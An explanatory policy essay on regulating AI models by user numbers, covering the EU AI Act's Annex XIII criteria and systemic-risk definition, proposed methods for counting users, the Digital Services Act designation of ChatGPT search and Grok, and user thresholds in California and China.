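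One advantage of designation over the compute threshold is that a model can leave the tier when circumstances change. Under Article 52 of the AI Act, a developer can ask for a reassessment six months after the decision if it has new, detailed and objective reasons. If the European Commission designated the model mainly because of its popularity, losing most of its users would presumably be such a reason.

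### The two user criteria in Annex XIII

Annex XIII, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, has seven criteria. Three concern the model's parameters, training data and training compute. Two concern the types of input and output it handles and how well it performs, including how autonomously it can work. The last two concern users.

Criterion (f) is "whether it has a high impact on the internal market due to its reach". The Act presumes such an impact once the developer has made the model available to "at least 10 000 registered business users established in the Union". A business user is a company or professional that obtains a model to use it or build on it. Criterion (g) is "the number of registered end-users", for which the Act sets no threshold.

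The presumption in (f) is weaker than the one for compute. Passing 10^25 operations is enough for classification unless the developer successfully objects. When a model passes 10,000 business users, the Act presumes only that it has a high impact on the market. The Commission must still weigh that impact with the other criteria in an "overall assessment" (Recital 111), and could decide against designation. It could also designate a model with 9,000 business users if the other evidence were strong enough.

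The 10,000 threshold is also easy to reach, because (f) covers businesses that can get the model, whether or not they use it. If a cloud company has 10,000 registered business customers in the EU, adding a model to its catalogue arguably makes the model available to all of them immediately. A chatbot with 80 million consumers and no business customers would not meet the presumption. Its registered users would count under (g), but a literal reading leaves out anyone who uses it without an account.

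The Commission can address some of these problems without a new law. Article 52 empowers it to specify and update the criteria in Annex XIII through delegated acts, which are rules it adopts under powers given by the legislature. It could use a delegated act to define a registered end-user or add a figure to criterion (g), but not to rewrite the definition of systemic risk, which is in Article 3.

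### Whether wide use is enough on its own

Several passages suggest that a model could qualify because of its reach, the number of people who interact with it directly. Recital 110 describes systemic risks as increasing "with model capabilities and model reach". Under Recital 111, a model presents systemic risks if it has high-impact capabilities "or significant impact on the internal market due to its reach". In early 2025, the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a set of questions and answers, gave reach as one reason why a model below the state of the art might pose systemic risks.

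The obstacle is the definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65), which has three parts. The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of negative effects on, for example, health, safety and fundamental rights. It must also be able to spread at scale through products that other companies build on the models. Reach can satisfy the second part, but the first must still be met. A recital can help a court interpret an article but cannot override it, and Recital 111 itself starts from the premise that systemic risks "result from particularly high capabilities".

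*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2025) concludes that high-impact capabilities are necessary for classification. It considers three readings of the word "specific". The example of a popular chatbot that reinforces gender stereotypes in its stories shows how these readings differ.

On the narrowest reading, a risk qualifies only if less advanced models don't pose that category of risk at all. Gender stereotypes would not qualify, because older models produce them too. But older models can also give some help with cyberattacks, so this reading would exclude many of the risks the Act is plainly meant to cover.

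Another reading is that a risk qualifies only if it is much greater with the most advanced models than with older ones. Help with cyberattacks qualifies if the most advanced models make a successful attack much more likely or more damaging. Gender stereotypes do not qualify if old and new models are about equally biased, even if the total harm is very large.

Under the broadest reading, the risk need only come from an ability that the most advanced models have, such as writing text, even if other models have it too. Gender stereotypes would then qualify. Hacker and colleagues would like the law to work this way, but they think the current text calls for a comparison of risk levels. Article 51 ties high-impact capabilities to benchmarks and compute, which would make little sense if the term included ordinary writing. The Commission's guidelines also treat these capabilities as specific to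 the most advanced models.

There is a good argument against the stricter reading, under which point (b) of Article 51 also requires capabilities that match those of the most advanced models. A model with such capabilities already falls under point (a), however little compute its training took, so the words "or an impact" in point (b) would seem to add nothing. A defender of the stricter reading could reply that point (b) is still useful as a procedure, because it lets the Commission act on a broad range of evidence when benchmarks are inconclusive. But that does not explain why the legislature mentioned impact separately.

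Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle the question. Until it does, designation is legally safest for a model that has many users and is nearly as capable as the leading models despite its low training compute. Better training methods are making such models more common. A company with a popular but weak model would have good grounds to challenge designation. Annex XIII can probably correct some errors in how the compute threshold measures capability, but it may not cover a simple companion chatbot, even one with 50 million users.

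Under the stricter reading, an older model could also leave the tier when better models come out, because its capabilities may no longer match the most advanced ones, even though just as many people use it in the same way. Hacker and colleagues call this a "moving target problem". They propose defining systemic risk without reference to the most advanced models and stating separately which models the duties cover. A legislature could still limit the duties to large developers or highly capable models, but it would openly give cost and enforcement as its reasons, without implying that other models are safe.

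### No known designation so far

As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have designated any model under Annex XIII or published the list of systemic-risk models that Article 52 requires. In its early 2025 answers, it promised to clarify how it would classify models. A year later, it had given the criteria for designation low priority, according to an internal document described in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026).

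The amendments of July 2026 left Articles 51 and 52 unchanged, and the European Commission's summary of the proposal behind the amendments lists no change to Annex XIII. However, a note in the Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* describes the compute threshold of 10^25 as "currently under review".

The Commission can now enforce the rules on general-purpose models. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Commission's AI Office sent developers the first formal requests on 24 August 2026, with extra questions for those with systemic-risk models. The office could presumably ask a developer how many people use its model, but the answer would be hard to interpret without an agreed method of counting.

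### Who counts as a user

Röttger and colleagues propose such a method in their 2025 study for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service. They recommend reach as one consideration among several and leave open how much weight it should have. The study does not represent the Commission's position.

The study counts people who give a model an input and get a response, for example by typing a question into a chatbot, uploading a document for analysis or generating an image. Röttger and colleagues exclude people who only read articles that a model wrote or see posts that a model selected, because almost everyone on the internet comes across the output of the major models, and counting them would not help to tell one popular model from another.

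The exclusion makes the count practical, but it leaves out some people whom a model strongly affects. If 2,000 recruiters use a model to screen five million job applicants, the model's reach is 2,000. Other parts of the AI Act regulate AI in hiring, which reduces the problem there. A model that writes news for millions of readers would also have a tiny reach, and the high-risk rules may not cover it.

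For each model, a company would count the users who send more than N requests in a period T. Röttger and colleagues suggest a month for T. They do not choose a value for N, but think it should be above one, so that people who try a model once do not count, and low enough to include casual users. How a company counts depends on how people reach the model:

- On a website or app with accounts, it counts registered users.
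- On a website or app without accounts, it counts IP addresses, the numbers that identify connections to the internet.
- On an application programming interface (API), through which other companies' software sends requests to the model, it counts the customers who send them.

Accounts give the best figures, because one account usually belongs to one person. IP addresses are less accurate because a phone may use several in a day, which raises the count, and a family or an office may share one, which lowers it. Software can also make users appear to be in another country, which matters because the count would cover only the EU.

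API figures are the hardest to interpret, since one customer may be a student testing a program or an app with millions of users. Röttger and colleagues therefore combine them with figures from the apps themselves. They reject counting API requests because one customer can send a great many, and they reject counting access keys because a customer can create several and a key isn't tied to a particular model.

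### A threshold for reporting and another for duties

Under the proposal, every company that offers a model to users would report its figures, whether or not it developed the model. To spare small companies the burden, reporting would start only when enough people use any of the general-purpose models a company offers. Röttger and colleagues expect this threshold to be in the thousands of users and think hundreds of companies would have to report. A company above the threshold would have to keep reporting until it could show that it had fallen below.

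They prefer a threshold based on user numbers to one based on staff or revenue, because a small company can serve a very large number of people. A regulator could adjust the threshold until the reports covered, for example, 90% of all use or the 100 largest companies.

Each month, the companies would send the regulator a simple table with one row per model. The regulator would add up each model's figures across all companies and compare the total with a second, much higher threshold. Only this trigger threshold would affect whether the model's developer faced stricter duties. The study suggests setting it in the millions, so that it covers only the most popular models.

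Nobody can set either threshold well yet, because there is little public information about how many people in the EU use each model. Röttger and colleagues suggest that companies start reporting these numbers several months before the regulator fixes the thresholds. REACH's legislators set tonnage bands for an industry that already kept records of its output, whereas an AI regulator would first have to collect the records.

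### Why downloads and surveys will not do

Röttger and colleagues reject public numbers, such as a model's downloads or searches for its name, as too remote from actual use, although they would be easier to obtain. A download total never falls, so it can't show that people have stopped using a model. It usually doesn't show how many downloads came from the EU, and it doesn't exist for models that a company keeps on its own computers. Like any count of copies, it also doesn't measure how many people use the model, since one copy may serve millions of people or none. Companies could also manipulate many public measures.

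The regulator could survey people instead of relying on companies, but most people do not know which model they are using. Someone who uses ChatGPT knows that, but probably does not know whether the answers came from the version of GPT-4o dated 6 August 2024. The regulator would also have to survey a large, representative sample in every member state, perhaps monthly, to notice when a model crossed the threshold.

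Röttger and colleagues accept that a survey could give reasonable estimates for a whole service or family of models, which makes surveys useful for checking the numbers companies report. Suppose a company reports two million EU users for its chatbot when the true number is 20 million. The EU has about 450 million people, so a random sample of 10,000 would include about 44 users if the company's figure were correct, but about 444 given the true number. One survey a year would easily reveal this discrepancy, even if no respondent knew which model they had used.

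### One open model with several hosts

Users are hardest to count for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, because many companies can offer the same model. The table gives invented monthly figures for such a model in the EU.

| Company | What it counts | Users reported |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Accounts on its chatbot | 3,000,000 |
| Developer | IP addresses on a page that needs no account | 800,000 |
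| Cloud host | API customers | 20,000 |
| Language-learning app that uses the cloud host | Accounts | 4,000,000 |
| Search company that runs its own copy | Accounts | 2,500,000 |
| Total | | 10,320,000 |

This total counts some people more than once. Suppose that one million people use both the developer's chatbot and the search company's service, and that the 800,000 IP addresses belong to only 500,000 people. The total is then 1.3 million too high, and about 9.02 million people use the model. The total also counts the language-learning app as a customer of the cloud host, but this adds only one user.

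Röttger and colleagues expect double counting to have a negligible effect. They are probably right about API customers, who make up only 0.2% of the total here even if all of them are also counted elsewhere. People who use several services cause a larger error. In this example the total is 14% too high, so the model would wrongly cross a trigger of ten million. Companies could remove the duplicates by comparing their user lists, but that would seriously intrude on privacy for a modest gain in accuracy. The regulator could instead estimate the overlap from a survey and treat a total close to the trigger as uncertain.

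A missing report can cause a larger error. If the language-learning app does not report, the total falls to 6.32 million, about 30% too low. The cloud host's report does not fill the gap, because it lists the app's four million users as one customer. The proposal therefore depends on finding every popular app that runs on the model, including apps whose makers do not think of themselves as AI companies.

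The AI Act may not empower the Commission to require those reports. Röttger and colleagues use "provider" for any company that makes a model available to users, and do not address whether the Act allows such reporting. In the Act, a provider is the company that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name. According to the European Commission, the rules on general-purpose models apply only to such providers. The cloud host, the app and the search company would therefore not have to report under those rules. The developer could report only the 3.8 million users it can see, well under half of the total.

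The full proposal would thus probably require new legislation. The developer's own figures would include a larger share of users for a closed model than for an open one, because the developer of a closed model runs it itself or licenses a few cloud companies to do so, and could require those companies to share their counts. A user threshold enforced under the present law would therefore tend to cover closed models more fully than open ones, which is the opposite of what Röttger and colleagues want.

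Even with complete reports, the duties might come too late for an open model, because the developer cannot recall copies that people already have. The European Commission recognises this and notes that developers of open systemic-risk models may need to assess and reduce risks before release. But a developer whose model unexpectedly becomes popular would learn of its duties only after release.

### Users who appear in no report

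The study covers private services as well as public ones. With a reporting threshold of 5,000 users, a bank that runs a model on its own computers for 40,000 employees would report, but a hospital that does the same for 900 employees would not.

Röttger and colleagues expect a few large companies to serve most users, so leaving small companies out of the reports should matter little overall. This may be wrong for a particular model. If 10,000 organisations each ran the same open model for 900 people, nine million people would use it without appearing in any report. REACH has the same gap when many companies each import less than a tonne of a substance. Lowering the reporting threshold to 500 would close the gap in this example but would require 10,000 more reports every month.

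The study also leaves out people who run a model at home for their own use. They are unlikely to add millions of users to a model, and requiring them to report would be impractical. Models built into phones and laptops are harder to leave out. A phone maker might install a model on 50 million devices in the EU, and the model could answer requests without sending the company any data. The company would know how many devices it had sold, but not how many owners had sent more than N requests. It could find out by having each phone report its use, but that would reduce the privacy that makes such models attractive.

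A company that runs 1,000 software agents on a model all day may count as one API customer, although its agents send far more requests than 1,000 people would. The count is designed to measure how many people a model might influence, so a user threshold would not detect a large increase in autonomous work.

### New versions and mixed services

Developers often release new versions of a model, and counting users separately for each version can understate how widely the model is used. Suppose a chatbot has 24 million users, of whom nine million use the newest version, eight million the previous one and seven million an older one. If legal duties applied from ten million users, no version would reach the threshold.

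The Commission's interpretation of the Act largely solves this problem. It treats all versions that a developer derives from one large pre-training run as the same model, even if the developer sells them under different names. The users of all three versions would then count toward one total, which would exceed the trigger by a wide margin. The developer could use its account records to avoid counting anyone twice.

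Versions from separate pre-training runs would still count separately. A company could run a small model for free users, a medium one for subscribers and a large one for difficult questions, and send each request to whichever was cheapest. Suppose N is ten and someone who uses the service almost every day sends 24 requests in a month, eight to each model. That person would not count as a user of any of the three. Adding up requests across the whole service would solve this, but the AI Act's stricter tier applies to models.

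A new pre-training run also starts a new user count. If a developer replaces its model every eight months and the Commission takes six months to gather evidence and designate each one, the stricter duties apply for only two months in every eight. The 24 million people using the chatbot may not notice the change. The Commission could shorten the gap by using the old model's audience to predict the new one's, since a developer that moves all its users to a new model knows roughly how many people will use it.

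The Commission treats a company that modifies another company's open model as the provider of a new model only if the changes significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a guide, it looks for modifications that use more than a third of the original training compute. Adding the users of lightly modified versions to the original model's total would be consistent with this approach, but the study has no rule for doing so. A host might not know which original a modified version came from, especially if someone had renamed it.

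### Figures that only the companies have

Röttger and colleagues conclude that companies have to report the figures themselves, because no one else can measure a model's reach accurately. Most companies probably track their users already. But a company close to the threshold would save money by reporting a slightly lower number, and it would make many small decisions that affect the count, such as whether to include inactive accounts or users whose location is unclear.

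Companies' compliance with an existing duty gives some reason for concern. The AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of the training data for each general-purpose model. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that an Irish research group looking for these summaries in August 2026 found 39 and, in a preliminary analysis, judged that another 20 were missing. The group considered most of the summaries it assessed too vague to be useful.

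The group often could not tell which models a summary covered. Google published one summary for a family of models that differed significantly, while Anthropic and Mistral published separate summaries for models in the same family. OpenAI had a summary for GPT 5.6 Luna but none for GPT 5.6 Sol, and the group did not know whether one was based on the other. A regulator would need to know this to decide whether to add two models' users together. The European Commission acknowledges that establishing whether a release is a new model may require unpublished technical details.

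A user count is easier to check than a description of training data, because it is a single number and companies often publish similar figures to attract investors. If a company told investors that its chatbot had 30 million European users but told the regulator that its models had five million in total, it would have to explain the difference. The regulator could also compare a cloud host's list of large customers with the companies that had filed reports. None of these checks is precise enough to distinguish 9.9 million users from 10.1 million, so they would work better with a trigger that starts an investigation than with one that automatically imposes costly duties.

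### Whether the duties suit a popular model

If a model entered the stricter tier because of its user numbers, its developer would have the same duties as the developer of any other systemic-risk model. Röttger and colleagues judged the third draft of the Code of Practice broadly compatible with addressing harms from wide use. The final version, from July 2025, can also cover these harms but concentrates on other risks.

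The final Code recognises systemic risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It also lists features that can make a risk more serious, including that the risk grows with reach. But the specific risks it singles out are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control over a model, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Hacker and colleagues point out that this list omits fundamental rights, apart from some overlap with manipulation. Large-scale discrimination and false information are not on it.

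A developer must still look for other systemic risks among the five broad types, so its assessment could include discrimination. However, the Code also requires a systemic risk to be specific to high-impact capabilities, as Article 3(65) does. Suppose the Commission designates a model because 50 million people use it and it gives biased career advice. The developer could argue that much older models are just as biased, so the bias isn't a systemic risk and needs no further work. It would then have to test whether a fairly weak model can help with a biological attack, but it wouldn't have to examine the bias that led to the designation.

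The Code is voluntary, and a developer may show in another way that it meets its duties. The difficulty remains, because the Act's own duties also concern systemic risks and so depend on the same definition. Manipulation is the listed risk that fits a popular chatbot best, since a more persuasive model can influence each user more. Incident reporting is also useful, because a popular model produces enough cases to study. Protection against theft is pointless for a model whose parameters are already public.

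The Code's drafters also assumed that the safety chapter would apply to only about 5 to 15 developers, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. A user threshold covering only the few most popular models might add little to that number, since the largest AI companies make many of them. If the threshold brought in developers of simpler models, the Commission would need staff who could judge evidence about bias and emotional dependence as well as cyberattacks. It would also need a shorter set of duties for those developers, starting with studies of how their models affect users.

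## User thresholds already applied to AI services

On 31 August 2026, the European Commission placed ChatGPT in the strictest tier of the Digital Services Act because its search feature had far more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. California and China also have AI rules with user thresholds, both much lower. The user criteria in Annex XIII of the AI Act do not appear to have put any model in that law's stricter tier.

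### The 45 million threshold

The strictest tier covers search engines and online platforms (services that publish their users' material). The threshold is 45 million monthly active recipients, averaged over six months, which is about a tenth of the EU's population. The reason, according to the recitals in the Council of the EU's text, is that a service's risks "may have a disproportionate impact in the Union" once it reaches such a large share of the population.

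If the EU's population changes by 5% or more, the Commission must reset the threshold to 10% of the new total, according to the copy of the Act in legalblog.ie's *Large Platforms & Engines*. The threshold therefore keeps its meaning over time, unlike a fixed number of training operations.

A service that passes the threshold takes on the duties only after the Commission designates it. The Commission can rely on the company's own figures, figures it requests or any other information it has, and it can designate a service even if the company refuses to report. The duties begin four months after the Commission notifies the company. A service loses the designation only after its average has stayed below 45 million for a full year.

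### Who counts as an active recipient

A person counts towards the monthly total if they see information on the service's screen once, even if they do not register, click on anything or buy anything. Where possible, a company should count someone who uses both its website and its app as one person. It may leave out automated visitors if it can identify them without extra tracking. The owner of a website that appears in search results is not a recipient of the search engine.

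This count is broader than the one Röttger and colleagues propose for AI models, which leaves out people who try a model once or twice. It measures how many people a service reaches, but it counts someone who looks up one train time the same as someone who talks to a chatbot for five hours a day.

The main court ruling on counting users concerns Zalando, a German online fashion shop. Zalando sells its own stock and also lets other sellers use its site, but only the second activity makes it an online platform. More than 83 million people used the site each month. Zalando argued that only about 30 million should count, based on the other sellers' share of sales. The EU's General Court rejected this argument in September 2025, according to *The General Court dismisses Zalando’s appeal* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025). Zalando could not tell which visitors had seen the other sellers'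 information, partly because some products had the same page regardless of who sold them, so the Commission could count all visitors.

Under the ruling, a company's uncertainty about its user numbers counts against it. *Zalando v Commission* (2025), an analysis by the Irish law firm A&L Goodbody, notes that Zalando could have used a lower figure if it had had a reliable way to separate the two groups. Garot (2026), in *On the importance of "average monthly active recipients" (AMAR)*, explains that the Court was also less concerned about overcounting, because the figure is used only to determine whether a service is above the threshold. It makes no difference whether a service with 80 million recipients reports 80 or 90 million, but an undercount could let a service escape its duties.

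Overcounting matters close to the threshold. The gaming platform Roblox, which the Commission designated on the same day as ChatGPT, had reported 46.6 million users, so an overcount of less than 4% would have been enough to put it over the threshold. The Court accepted that companies may set a minimum visit length of 3 to 45 seconds, depending on the service, and a choice within that range could easily change a count by 4%.

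Zalando also argued that the criterion should be how dangerous a platform is, not how many users it has. The Court replied that a marketplace with this many users can expose a significant part of the population to dangerous or illegal products. However, it asked only whether the criterion was "manifestly inappropriate", which is a lenient test. The ruling therefore shows that a legislature may use a user threshold, but not that user numbers are a good measure of risk. Garot reads one passage of the ruling as acknowledging that social media may pose greater risks than marketplaces with the same number of users.

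A week later, the same court ruled that the Commission must set a single counting method in a delegated act. Meta and TikTok had challenged the fees that the largest services pay for their own supervision. These fees depend partly on user numbers, so even a company far above 45 million users has a reason to report a low number. The Court annulled the fee decisions but kept them in effect temporarily, and gave the Commission a year to adopt the method. The Commission appealed, and Zalando filed its own appeal in November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Zalando filed appeal before Court of Justice of the European Union*. At the end of July 2026, both appeals were pending and the Commission had not adopted a method.

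### From 11 million to 186 million search users

OpenAI publishes a user count for ChatGPT search, the feature that searches the web, but not for ChatGPT as a whole. The first two figures below come from The Decoder's *ChatGPT Search reaches approximately 41 million monthly users in the EU*, and the last comes from OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*.

| Six months ending | Average monthly active recipients in the EU |
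|---|---|
| October 2024 | 11.2 million |
| March 2025 | 41.3 million |
| September 2025 | 120.4 million |
| March 2026 | 159.1 million |
| September 2026 | 185.6 million |

When OpenAI published the third figure in October 2025, a Commission spokesperson said that the Commission had begun an assessment and would decide case by case whether the Act applied (Euronews, 2025). The Commission hoped to finish in the first quarter of 2026, according to Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform*. It was still assessing the service when OpenAI published the fourth figure in late April (Brandstätter, 2026, *OpenAI user growth revives questions over classification under EU digital law*), and it designated the service four months later.

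Reports differ on when the new duties begin. MLex's *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox receive designations under EU’s DSA* (2026) gives the end of November, while PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) gives the end of December. The European Commission's own notice, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, gives the services four months from notification, "i.e. by January 2027". If the Commission notified OpenAI on the day of the announcement, the four months end on 31 December, and a few days' delay would move the date into January. The November date is therefore a month too early, and the strictest duties do not yet apply to ChatGPT in early December 2026.

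The delay between ChatGPT search crossing the threshold and its first duty is much longer than four months. ChatGPT search's average user count was 41.3 million at the end of March 2025 and 120.4 million at the end of September. If growth was steady, it crossed the 45 million threshold in the first half of April, which makes the delay about 20 months. Even if nearly all the growth came at the end of September, the delay would be 15 months.

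About six of the 20 months passed before OpenAI published a figure above the threshold, because companies have to report only twice a year. The Commission then took ten months to decide, and OpenAI gets four months to prepare. The latest user count by the time the duties start is more than four times the threshold and equal to about two-fifths of the EU's population.

Some of this delay was avoidable. The Act lets regulators ask a fast-growing service for more frequent user counts. The Commission designated its first group of services, including Zalando, in April 2023, less than ten weeks after the deadline for their first user counts. With monthly counts and a decision that quick, ChatGPT's duties would have started about seven months after it crossed the threshold. Its search users would still have nearly tripled in that time. A user threshold for a product that spreads this quickly has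 to be well below the number of users at which the legislature wants the duties to apply.

### Why the count covers search and not chat

Most of the ten months probably went to a legal question rather than to counting users, since 120 million clearly exceeds the threshold of 45 million. The strictest tier covers only search engines and online platforms, and the legislature defined both terms before ChatGPT existed.

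The Act defines a search engine as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites. ChatGPT can do that, but it can also answer from what the model learned in training. The European Commission calls it a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) point out in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that search users are only a fraction of ChatGPT's users, and that most people experience it as a chat.

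The Commission could have called ChatGPT an online platform instead. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, argues that this might have helped OpenAI, because platforms have a "safe harbour", meaning they are generally not liable for what their users post. But treating a chatbot as a platform would imply that its answers are someone else's material, and the Zalando ruling counts against that. The Court held that Zalando's sales of its own stock are not a platform service, because the information about them comes from Zalando itself. A chatbot's answers likewise come from the company's own model.

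It is unclear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. Drawing on reporting by Politico, Stan says, for example, that a request for a list of candidates in a local election should fall under the Act, but a conversation about whom to vote for may not, although misinformation could appear in either.

Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that the chat function could be one of the "related systems" whose risks OpenAI must assess along with those of its service. They add that even if it isn't, OpenAI would have to examine the model because its training and design affect the search answers. The Commission has said it can investigate related systems "where applicable", which leaves open whether the chat function is one.

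Their second argument holds for some harms. If a model tends to give one party's view of a news story, an assessment of its search answers should find that, and correcting the model would probably improve the chat too. The argument is weaker for harms that arise mainly in long private conversations. Someone who tells a chatbot every night that they are lonely may never cause it to search the web, so an assessment limited to search could overlook emotional dependence, even though the Act lists effects on mental well-being as a risk.

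The Commission has designated parts of services before. According to Vermeulen and Lemoine, it designated Snapchat for its social network but not its private messages. PPC Land reports that in January 2026 the Commission designated WhatsApp because 51.7 million people used Channels, a public broadcast feature. Excluding private messages makes sense for a messaging app, because a message between two friends does not spread to the public. A chatbot is different because the same model answers everyone, so a fault in it can affect millions of private conversations at once.

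If only search users count, a companion chatbot with 50 million users and no web search would probably have no active recipients in the relevant sense, unless another feature, such as a public gallery of user-made characters, turned it into a platform. A company just above the threshold could also lower its count by having its chatbot search the web less often. The chatbot's answers about current events would then tend to be less accurate, even though the service would have just as many users.

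A company can count its search and chat users separately. *Digital Services Act (EU 2022/2065)*, published by the search company DuckDuckGo, reports 22.2 million users of the company's search engine for the period to June 2026 and about 0.6 million users of its chatbot service, Duck.ai. The Duck.ai estimate has a margin of error as large as the estimate itself, which would be a serious problem near a threshold but hardly matters at 0.6 million.

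### What OpenAI will have to do

OpenAI's first duty is to assess risks by the date the duties begin and at least once a year after that. The assessment must cover four groups of risks: illegal content; fundamental rights; elections and public security; and a group that includes public health, the protection of minors and people's mental and physical well-being. OpenAI must consider how severe and how probable each risk is, and may also consider how many people a harm would affect and whether it could be reversed.

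Most of these risks add up across users. A search assistant that gives one voter in 1,000 the wrong polling date does little harm in a town, but with 185.6 million users it would misinform 185,600 people if every user asked. Vermeulen and Lemoine add that newspapers lose readers if people get their news from ChatGPT without visiting the sites it draws on. No single conversation causes that harm, which depends almost entirely on scale.

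The company must then reduce the risks it has found with measures that are reasonable, proportionate and effective. The Act's examples include changing a service's design, testing its algorithms, checking users' ages and helping minors get support. For ChatGPT, a suitable measure might be to improve how it responds to users who show signs of suicidal thinking, provided those chats are within the scope of the assessment.

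Every year, the company must pay for an independent audit of its compliance. The auditor's fee may not depend on the result, and the same auditor may not audit the company for more than ten years in a row. If the opinion is not fully positive, the company has a month to adopt a report explaining what it will change or why it will not follow the recommendations. An audit is most useful for questions with countable answers, such as how often a safeguard worked in 10,000 real conversations.

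Researchers may also get access to data. Those whom a regulator has vetted can request data that helps them study systemic risks or the company's measures against them, while others can use whatever is publicly accessible on the service. Access to public data is less useful for studying ChatGPT than a social network, because most conversations are private. Vetted access could supply a rate of harm per user that doesn't come from the developer, which is what research on harms from wide use most lacks, but this may take time. According to PPC Land, applicants had withdrawn six of the eight applications that the German regulator had received by the end of 2025.

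These rules do little about risks that do not depend on public use, such as the theft of a model or an incident during internal testing. A model's help with a biological attack could perhaps count as a risk to public security, but the audits and user data would be poor tools for detecting it.

The Act counts the users of a service rather than the users of each model, so OpenAI cannot restart the count by replacing the model behind ChatGPT, or divide it by sending easy questions to a smaller model. However, nobody adds up the users of different services that run on the same model. If 100 companies each used the same model to build a search assistant with a million users, the model would reach up to 100 million people while every service stayed far below the threshold.

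OpenAI could be fined up to 6% of its worldwide annual revenue, but probably not soon. The Commission designated the shopping platform Temu in May 2024, opened proceedings five months later and fined it €200 million in May 2026 for failing to properly assess the risks of illegal products. On the same timetable, a fine for ChatGPT would come in August 2028, more than three years after its search feature passed 45 million users.

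### Grok and the user count of X

Grok, xAI's chatbot, came under the same duties without any count of its own users because it is built into the social network X, which the Commission had designated in 2023, when it was still called Twitter. On 26 January 2026, the Commission opened an investigation into Grok and X's recommender systems, the software that chooses which posts people see. PPC Land links the investigation to fears about child safety. X's €120 million fine in December 2025 was for other matters, including its public record of advertisements.

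The timing for Grok is the reverse of ChatGPT's. A designated service must assess a new feature before releasing it if the feature is likely to have a critical impact on the risks. X must therefore assess a major addition to Grok before anyone uses it, because X already has the 45 million users that trigger the duty. This weakens the objection that a user threshold always applies too late, at least for companies that add AI to a service with a large existing audience.

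A start-up that released a copy of Grok as a separate app would owe none of the strictest duties until the app qualified as a search engine or platform, passed 45 million users and received a designation. The two products could be equally dangerous on the first day, but the difference in duties is justified because X can put its chatbot in front of tens of millions of people that same day.

### California's threshold of one million

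California's AI Transparency Act, which is separate from the state's law on frontier models, applies to companies whose generative AI systems are accessible to the public in California and have more than one million monthly visitors or users. The wording does not clearly limit that count to people in the state, and a worldwide count would cover many more companies.

The legislature passed the Act in 2024 as Senate Bill 942. A 2025 amendment, Assembly Bill 853, delayed the Act's start date from 1 January to 2 August 2026. It also added duties for large online platforms from 2027 and for makers of cameras and other recording devices from 2028.

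A company above the threshold must offer a free tool that lets anyone check whether its system made or altered an image, video or sound recording. It must also embed a hidden mark in such material and let users add a visible label. These duties don't cover text, so they wouldn't address bad written advice from a chatbot.

One million users is a reasonable threshold for this purpose, because labels become more useful as more of the images in circulation carry them. If the systems above the threshold make 95% of AI images, a newspaper that checks a suspicious picture with their tools will usually get an answer. But a fraudster who wants an unmarked picture can use a system with 50,000 users. The threshold is therefore better suited to keeping ordinary people from mistaking AI images for photographs than to preventing deliberate forgery.

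### China's assessments at launch and at scale

China sets a much lower user threshold for a narrower group of services. Its Interim Measures for anthropomorphic AI services, in force since 15 July 2026, apply to AI that imitates a human personality and interacts with people emotionally, such as companion chatbots. They appear to require a security assessment when a company launches such a service, and another when the service reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users.

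The assessment in the Cyberspace Administration of China's December 2025 draft included how many people use the service, their ages, how long they use it, and how the company recognises and responds to users in danger. A regulator would need these facts to judge whether people are becoming dependent on a chatbot.

| Rule | User threshold | Main duties above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act | 45 million monthly in the EU | Risk assessment, mitigation, audit, researcher access |
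| California AI Transparency Act | More than 1 million monthly | Detection tool and labels |
| China's Interim Measures | 1 million registered or 100,000 monthly | A further security assessment |

The Chinese monthly threshold equals about one in 14,000 people in the country, compared with one in ten people in the EU for the Digital Services Act. A companion chatbot with 5 million users would fall below both the EU's user threshold and its compute threshold, but would have 50 times the number of users in the Chinese threshold. Such a low threshold is easier to defend for companion services than for AI tools in general.

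In an assessment before launch, a developer can check how its chatbot replies to a test user who mentions suicide, whether a 12-year-old can sign up, and whether anyone is on duty to handle an emergency. It cannot yet know how many real users will become attached to the chatbot. In a later assessment at 100,000 monthly users, a problem that affects one person in 1,000 would affect about 100 people, which is enough to study. The developer would need far more users to measure much rarer harms.

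Requiring an assessment at launch creates work that a rule based only on scale avoids. Suppose 1,000 small companies launch companion chatbots and 20 of them ever reach 100,000 monthly users. A launch rule would require 1,000 assessments, 980 of them for services that few people will use. If each assessment took one employee two weeks, those 980 would take almost 38 years of work. That might be worthwhile for a chatbot that talks to lonely teenagers, since the 500th user can be harmed as easily as the five-millionth, but it would be hard to justify for a translation app.

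The EU's rule avoids that work but delays the strictest duties. ChatGPT search had some general duties as a search engine from the start, but it gained more than 100 million additional EU users between crossing the threshold and becoming subject to the first of its strictest duties. A short assessment at launch would have given the Commission a document to review before then. The question of whether ChatGPT is a search engine would also have come up in 2024, when the feature had about 11 million users.

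Neither approach helps if there is no third assessment. A rule with only the Chinese thresholds would require nothing new as a companion chatbot grew from one million to 50 million registered users, the range in which rare harms become measurable. The Digital Services Act handles this better by requiring a new assessment every year while the service stays in the tier.

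## Laws and proposals that combine compute, company size and users

Few laws on frontier models depend on compute alone. California, New York and Illinois use compute to decide which developers their laws cover, and revenue to decide how much each developer must do. None of the three states uses the number of users as a criterion. South Korea attaches different duties to different triggers.

### Compute and revenue in three American states

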